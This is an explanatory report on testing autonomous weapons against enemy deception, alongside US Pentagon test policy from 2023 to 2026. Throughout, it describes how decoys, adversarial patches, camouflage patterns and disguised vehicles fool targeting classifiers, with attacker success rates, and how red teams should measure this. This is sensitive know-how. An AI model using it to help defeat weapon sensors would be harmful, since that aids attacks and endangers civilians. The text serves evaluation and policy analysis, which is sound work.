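His solution is to compare the camera's label with the boat's movement on radar. The system flags a boat that the camera labels a pleasure boat if it moves or closes in faster than pleasure boats usually do near the port. In simulated attacks built from recorded boat tracks, the check on closing speed flagged about 95% of boats that came straight in at 15 to 20 knots.

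Together, the checks on speed and closing speed also flagged 12.3% of genuine recreational boats. That may be acceptable if a flag sends a patrol to take a look, but a weapon that treated a flag as a target label would wrongly label about one recreational boat in eight as a target.

The most direct danger is that an enemy makes civilian objects look like targets, as with the poles on tractors that could draw the seeker's attack. The enemy might do this to use up expensive munitions, or to have the weapon kill civilians and discredit the army that fired it.

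A decoy such as an inflatable tank is not a protected object, so attacking one in an empty field wastes a munition but does not count as a false target. If the same decoy stands beside an occupied house, the attack may kill the people inside, even though the weapon never labelled them or the house as a target. A test report should therefore count attacks on decoys separately and record what stood nearby.

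None of the experiments with vehicles or boats measured how often an alteration makes a system mistake a civilian object for a military one, so there is the least evidence about the error that matters most to civilians. It would be unwise to assume that this error is rare, since the researchers were able to choose the wrong label that the stickers on the stop sign produced.

### What a red team can show

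A red team is a group of testers who play the enemy. They might have a week, a truckload of nets and timber, and instructions to get a tank past the weapon's sensor undetected. In another exercise, they would try to make the weapon, with its warhead removed, select an empty bus as a target.

If the team succeeds in eight out of ten attempts, that shows the weakness exists, and the developer can work on it. If the team fails, that proves much less, because another team might have had a better idea. The Department of Defense warns that such tests rely on assumptions about the enemy's behaviour that may be wrong, and that adversaries conceal data and mislead American observers about their plans.

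A result therefore needs a description of what the red team had to work with. If a report states only that "the red team failed", readers can't tell whether the team spent an afternoon guessing or a month with the software. In the tests of boat patches, attackers succeeded 18% to 29% of the time when they had the software itself or a model from the same family, and 5% to 8% of the time when they had only a different kind of model. Each figure rests on fewer than 40 images, so the exact gap is uncertain. The Marines had no access to the software, but they had watched the machine for six days.

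The exercise also needs a comparison without deception. Shrestha and colleagues found that ordinary objects accounted for half to nine-tenths of the decals' apparent success against detectors. In the Marines' test, some of them would have had to walk normally towards the robot. A test of a tank hidden under a special net should include another tank under a plain tarpaulin.

Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many tricks both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 tricks that work and the other finds 10, with four in common. If the second team's tricks are a fair sample of all those that work, the first team has found 40% of the total. That makes about 30 tricks, of which the two teams have found 18. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will think of the obvious tricks first.

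Computer-generated patterns can make it easy to test more ways of fooling a detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) offers its patterns to armed forces as a digital tool for testing their own detectors, but expressly does not claim that they would hide a real person. If a pattern fools a detector on stored images, that is a reason to stage a live trial, but its failure on those images would prove little about whether nets and branches would work.

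### Why test results age

Once a weapon is in service, the enemy can study its wreckage and note which vehicles it attacked and which it ignored. He will then copy whatever disguise worked. In the example above, the missed-target rate rises from 6.8% to 24.2% as the disguise spreads, although the developer has not changed the software.

As with the trucks under branches, the measured error rate for one disguise stays valid longer than the estimate of how often that disguise occurs, which may be out of date within weeks. The list of disguises becomes incomplete as soon as somebody invents a new one, as the Marines did in a day.

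An army could notice the change quickly if it saw every encounter. At a true miss rate of 6.8%, a weapon would miss four or more of 20 real targets only about 4% of the time. At 24.2%, it would do so about 75% of the time, so 20 encounters would probably be enough to detect the change. But armies rarely learn of the targets their weapons missed. They would have to stage the encounters themselves, using their own vehicles under the kinds of cover the enemy has begun to use, and repeat this throughout the war.

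Retraining helps, but the new version needs fresh evidence, and the enemy can adapt to it too. So the date of a red-team exercise matters as much as its result, because a pass from before the weapon's first use is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform after a year of war.

Publishing detailed results would speed this up, because the enemy would not have to lose vehicles to learn which disguise works. Even naming the type of software might help the enemy, since attackers with a related model did better against the boat detector than those without one. A summary such as "the red team defeated the weapon in 30% of attempts" gives away much less, because it does not reveal how the team did it.

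### Deception costs effort, and people fall for it too

An enemy cannot deceive every sensor all the time. A commander might reasonably accept a weapon that the enemy can fool if doing so takes enough time and labour. For example, an attack boat travelling at 30 knots covers six nautical miles in 12 minutes. It would need at least 31 minutes if it stayed below both limits that Reifschneider sets for pleasure boats.

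The extra time helps the port only if someone uses it. A boat that approached at an angle and turned towards the port for the last mile typically arrived about half a minute after the alarm. Some deceptions, such as the cardboard box, also cost almost nothing.

The other reply is that human observers make the same mistakes. A disguised fishing boat can deceive a lookout as well as a camera. Reifschneider cites an experiment with simulated security cameras in which two-thirds of the operators missed a conspicuous event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. If soldiers miss 25% of tanks under a certain net and the weapon misses 30%, the weapon's failures with that net are hardly a reason to reject it.

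But people and software do not fall for all the same tricks. Root could hear the Marines giggling under their box, and HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes him recalling the smile on the man behind the fir tree. According to *VFACamou* (2026), people easily notice many of the patterns that deceive software, and its clothing design is meant to fool both. An operator who sees the picture in time may therefore catch some of the software's errors, though fewer as such designs improve.

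Copies of the same software also share weaknesses. Suppose soldiers and weapons each miss 30% of disguised tanks. Three soldiers judging independently would all miss the same tank only 2.7% of the time, but three weapons with identical software, looking from similar angles, could all miss it nearly 30% of the time. The 2.7% is optimistic, because soldiers with the same training share habits too, as the Patriot crews did. An army that sends a second weapon to make up for the first may gain very little, so testers should measure how often several weapons miss the same disguised vehicle.

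## Pentagon test guidance for autonomous systems, 2023 to 2026

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the military to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts. It replaced a 2012 directive. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, while semi-autonomous ones attack only what an operator has selected. In September 2025 the Pentagon added a guidebook on how to run such tests. Since the autumn of 2026 its leaders have been trying to get autonomous systems into service faster, with fewer repeated reviews and more reliance on results from combat.

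### What the directive requires

Developmental tests help engineers find and fix problems while building a weapon. Operational tests show whether soldiers can use it successfully in conditions like those of war. The directive requires both kinds of test, and they must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a test with undisguised tanks in an open field would not be enough.

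The duty continues once the weapon is in service. The armed service that owns it must collect data, test later changes and check that none of them has weakened a critical safety feature. It must also watch for changes in the surroundings that require new tests, such as a new kind of farm machine. For systems with AI, testers have to confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly on new data. Quick reprogramming helps against a new disguise, but every quick fix produces a version whose error rate nobody has measured.

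The directive defines failure more broadly than ISO 21448 defines a functional insufficiency. Its definition includes malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. Developers following the directive, unlike those following the car standard, could not leave the poles on tractors out of their analysis.

Under the same definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. Testers therefore need both the false-target rate and the missed-target rate.

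An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. If an operator rejects a wrong label in time, the system has produced a false target but no unintended engagement. A programme that counted only unintended engagements would therefore miss the errors that people caught.

### Who reviews the evidence

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The first time, they check that there are plans for realistic tests. The second time, they check that the tests have assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action.

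Many weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden attacks by missiles, drones or other objects. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably be exempt. The testing duties would still apply to it, but the three officials would not have to check the results. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons. The testing duties still apply after a waiver, but senior officials no longer have a set occasion to look at the evidence.

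An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Including countermeasures is sensible, but it is hard to say when a classifier has changed substantially. Retraining it on pictures of one new vehicle may alter most of its parameters, even though the weapon's mission and list of targets stay almost the same.

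### "Sufficient confidence" without a number

The directive sets no error rate or confidence level. A developer could claim "sufficient confidence" after 60 error-free encounters, which support an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate, or after 3,000, which support a bound of 0.1%.

The Pentagon has good reason not to set one numerical limit for all weapons. A missile fired at warships on the open sea may pass no civilian vessels, while a munition circling over a town passes hundreds of cars. The directive therefore links the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Each programme could still state its own limit before the test, as car makers are expected to do under ISO 21448.

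The directive has the under secretary of defense for research and engineering oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". No published threshold is known. The same official oversees the writing of concrete, testable requirements for all parts of a weapon that do not use AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides guidance on requirements for the parts that do, and on how to test them. In a modern weapon the classifier is one of the parts that use AI, so requirements for its error rate fall under the CDAO's guidance.

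### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department, which his administration calls the Department of War, to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) had dated the latest revision to January 2023. A limited search of the news up to early December found no report of a newer one, so it is not known whether the testing duties have changed.

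In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. An update could affect testing even if it left those duties unchanged, because the definitions determine which weapons need a senior review.

The presidential memorandum gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems for White House review. They are to publish these methods only "where appropriate", so the Pentagon may have a common standard that outsiders never see. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money.

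Another clause concerns control over suppliers but would also protect test evidence. The department must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Without such a rule, a supplier could replace the version that passed the test with an untested one.

The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The seeker that is not meant to attack in fog would therefore still need testing in fog. Testers would check whether it detects the fog and refrains from attacking, not whether it can find guns.

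### The 2025 guidebook

The guidebook that the Department of Defense published in September 2025 is mainly for government testers who work independently of the developer. It is advisory and cannot require a programme to meet any particular error rate. The difficulties it lists would be familiar to testers of driverless cars. AI components perform unpredictably in untested scenarios, and when no human is in control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designers, developers and testers.

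Another difficulty is that requirements are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. No weapon could clearly fail a requirement to "recognise enemy vehicles in villages", but a tester can check whether a weapon mislabels no more than one in 2,000 protected vehicles at up to 500 metres, by day and in clear weather. An older Pentagon instruction already tells testers to take part in writing a programme's requirements, but the guidebook acknowledges that in practice they have often had very little involvement.

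To deal with these difficulties, the guidebook recommends breaking the mission and the system into parts, testing in repeated rounds, and combining the evidence in an assurance case. It also recommends extensive simulation together with live, virtual and constructive testing. In military usage, "live" means real people with real equipment, "virtual" means real people in simulators, and "constructive" means simulated people with simulated equipment.

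| Method in the guidebook | What it involves | Counterpart for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | Argument that links test results to a claim about the system | Safety case |
| Live, virtual and constructive testing | Real trials combined with two kinds of simulation | Simulation, track and road tests |
| Outlier search and boundary testing | Software looks for unusual failures and for conditions in which performance starts to drop | Search for critical scenarios |
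| Runtime assurance | A simpler monitor steps in if the autonomous software crosses a limit | Monitor that brings the car to a safe stop |
| Post-acceptance testing | Tests continue after the military has accepted the system | Monitoring of cars in service |
| Adversarial testing | Testers try to cause errors, as an enemy would | Outside the scope of ISO 21448 |

The last column is an inference from what the methods do. In its summary, the department credits lessons learned and agile development rather than the car industry. In agile development, engineers make and test small changes in quick succession.

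### From a million simulated scenes to 60 flights

The seeker that mistakes tractors for guns shows how these methods fit together, again with invented numbers. The testers begin with a million simulated scenes, which run quickly, and find that the seeker mislabels 0.1% of tractors with long implements at 200 metres but 5% at 500 metres. They then run a few thousand slower, more faithful simulations between 400 and 600 metres, where the error rate changes fastest. Finally, they make 60 live flights past different tractors, which is all they have time for.

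The testers will learn most about the simulator if they make these flights at 500 metres, where it predicts about three errors. If they see ten, the simulator is almost certainly wrong, because a true error rate of 5% would produce ten or more less than once in a thousand such tests. They would learn little from the same 60 flights at 200 metres. Even if the real error rate were ten times the predicted one, the seeker would have a 55% chance of making no errors, in which case the testers would wrongly conclude that the simulator was accurate.

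The live flights therefore serve mainly to check the simulator, whose million scenes then support the claim about the error rate. The assurance case must state this openly, because 60 flights alone cannot support a bound of 0.1%. Another Pentagon instruction, which the guidebook summarises, requires programmes to validate every model and accredit it for a specific use.

### Certifying tasks and testing after acceptance

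The guidebook also includes task-based certification, which generally means approving a system for particular tasks, much as a driving licence covers only some classes of vehicle. An army could certify the seeker to attack tracked guns on open farmland and leave wheeled guns, which look more like tractors, for later. It could then use the weapon sooner without claiming more than the tests had shown. But the certificate would have to specify the conditions as well as the task, because finding tracked guns in a town is a different problem from finding them on farmland.

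The Pentagon has traditionally run the contractor's tests, developmental tests and operational tests one after another. The guidebook recommends overlapping them and continuing to test throughout the system's life, including after acceptance. This suits software that changes every few weeks, provided that testers record which version produced each result.

One section covers growth curves, the kind of projection that Zhao and colleagues would use for planning but not for safety decisions. Weapon testers have another reason to be careful with these projections, because an enemy's new disguise can make performance drop suddenly.

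### Other countries

The nearest thing to an international counterpart is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the guidebook, 58 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Japan and Australia. Russia, China, India and Iran have not.

The declaration is a statement of principles, not a test standard. It calls for rigorous testing of military AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning in service, the state that uses it should make sure that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The guidebook concludes that testers must examine the most dangerous uses as well as the most common ones. Scenario-based testing of cars follows the same reasoning.

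### Fewer people to check the evidence

Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation develops standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and judges whether their weapons have met the standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The armed services must still test their weapons, even in programmes the office does not oversee, but fewer people outside the programmes can now spot gaps in the testing, such as a test held only in winter.

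The CDAO is also short of staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 14 October that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. The division does not run weapon tests, but the directive requires AI in weapons to follow that plan.

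The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a general estimate, and some were at an early stage or were not weapons. However, when an autonomous weapon needs a senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that a monitoring regime exists before the weapon enters service, so not knowing would be unacceptable.

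### Combat as a test

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by 1 October 2027. In a letter of 19 October, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, explained how they would choose what to buy: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut" (quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology). The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones from a later memo. They cover robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

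A major advantage of combat as a test is that the enemy, the weather and the civilian traffic are real, so nobody has to guess the operational profile. West and Strasiser also insist that nobody will declare a system ready on the basis of documents alone, which is a fair criticism of programmes that look good only in documents.

Commanders who judge weapons by combat performance can choose the wrong one. Suppose two drones each encounter 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. One has a strict threshold and attacks 60 tanks and one civilian vehicle. The other has a loose threshold and attacks 80 tanks and ten civilian vehicles. If commanders count only destroyed tanks, they will buy more of the second drone, even though it attacks ten times as many civilian vehicles. To avoid this, they would have to investigate what each drone hit and set a limit on false targets before comparing the numbers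 of tanks.

Competitions have a different weakness: the winner's score usually overstates its ability. If ten equally good drones each have a 70% chance of finding a target, and each gets 20 attempts, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one of them succeeds 17 or more times by luck. The organisers would then credit that drone with a success rate of at least 85%, when its true rate is 70%. They can correct for this with little extra testing by running the winner again and using only the second result to estimate its performance.

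National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects a joint task force for autonomous warfare to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. People who will use a weapon have good reason to find out whether it works, but less reason to look for cases where it mistakes something else for a target, because those errors harm civilians more than the unit. A command under pressure to deploy drones quickly may also be reluctant to spend another winter on trials.

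### When old test data may count again

Two days before he created Project Agincourt, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of weapons and sensors against drones. These systems have to tell a hostile drone from a friendly one, a police helicopter or a small private plane. The memorandum concerns approvals and leaves the rules for operating the systems unchanged.

The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the department's announcement, which requires officials to use existing test data and approvals where relevant. The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials can give interim approval. An official who rejects a request must explain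 why in writing.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes how far the reuse extends. If another service or federal agency has already accepted a test result, officials must use it to speed up their own decision. (Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports, so some of the wording may have changed.)

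Much of this is reasonable. If the Army has reviewed a radar-guided gun, the Air Force will rarely learn anything new by reviewing the same documents. The services can also pool data from their encounters, and allies could do the same.

The rule on material changes is harder to apply to a learned classifier, because only a test can show whether retraining has created a new risk. Officials therefore should not require evidence of a new risk before allowing a test. It would be safer to treat every retraining as a material change until tests show otherwise.

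A new location can matter as much as new software, since the aircraft near a city base differ from those near a desert base. A short local test is a sensible compromise between repeating the full test and skipping it. Suppose a system has completed 3,000 encounters elsewhere without an error. Another 59 at the new base are too few to confirm a false-target rate of 0.1% there, but if the rate has risen to 5%, they have a 95% chance of producing at least one error. At ten encounters a day, the test would take less than a week.

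### The price of delay

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports Hegseth's argument that the pace of war is changing faster than the process that supports it, and cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Soldiers can die while a useful weapon waits for approval, and the enemy may learn to deceive the weapon's software before a long test is finished.

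Critics reply that testing is part of making a weapon work. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, and that testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations. A unit that does not know when its weapon fails may stop trusting it, or may trust it in conditions where it fails.

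The two sides disagree more about how much evidence is enough than about whether to test. The memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using a system, which is sound advice if they know both risks. At a hypothetical base, drones kill one soldier every two months on average, and 20 friendly aircraft a month fly within range of a new counter-drone weapon. The weapon has made no errors in 50 encounters with such aircraft, which puts the upper bound on its false-target rate at 5.8%. The results are therefore compatible with more than one attack on a friendly aircraft every month.

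Another 550 encounters without an error, at ten a day, would take 55 days and lower that figure to about one attack in ten months. On average, the delay would lead to about one more soldier's death. A single helicopter may carry a dozen people, so the longer test could be justified. If drones were killing ten soldiers a month, it probably would not be. The commander might also avoid the choice by accepting the weapon at once but switching it off whenever friendly aircraft are due, which is the kind of conditional approval the memorandum allows.

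Such conditions often rely on people, and the Pentagon expects their role to change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which the Pentagon foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor them, and possibly completely autonomous systems later. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that changes, tests in which an operator confirmed every target will no longer reflect how the weapon is used. Under the directive's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon would become an autonomous one, and it would need the senior review it had been able to skip unless another exemption applied.
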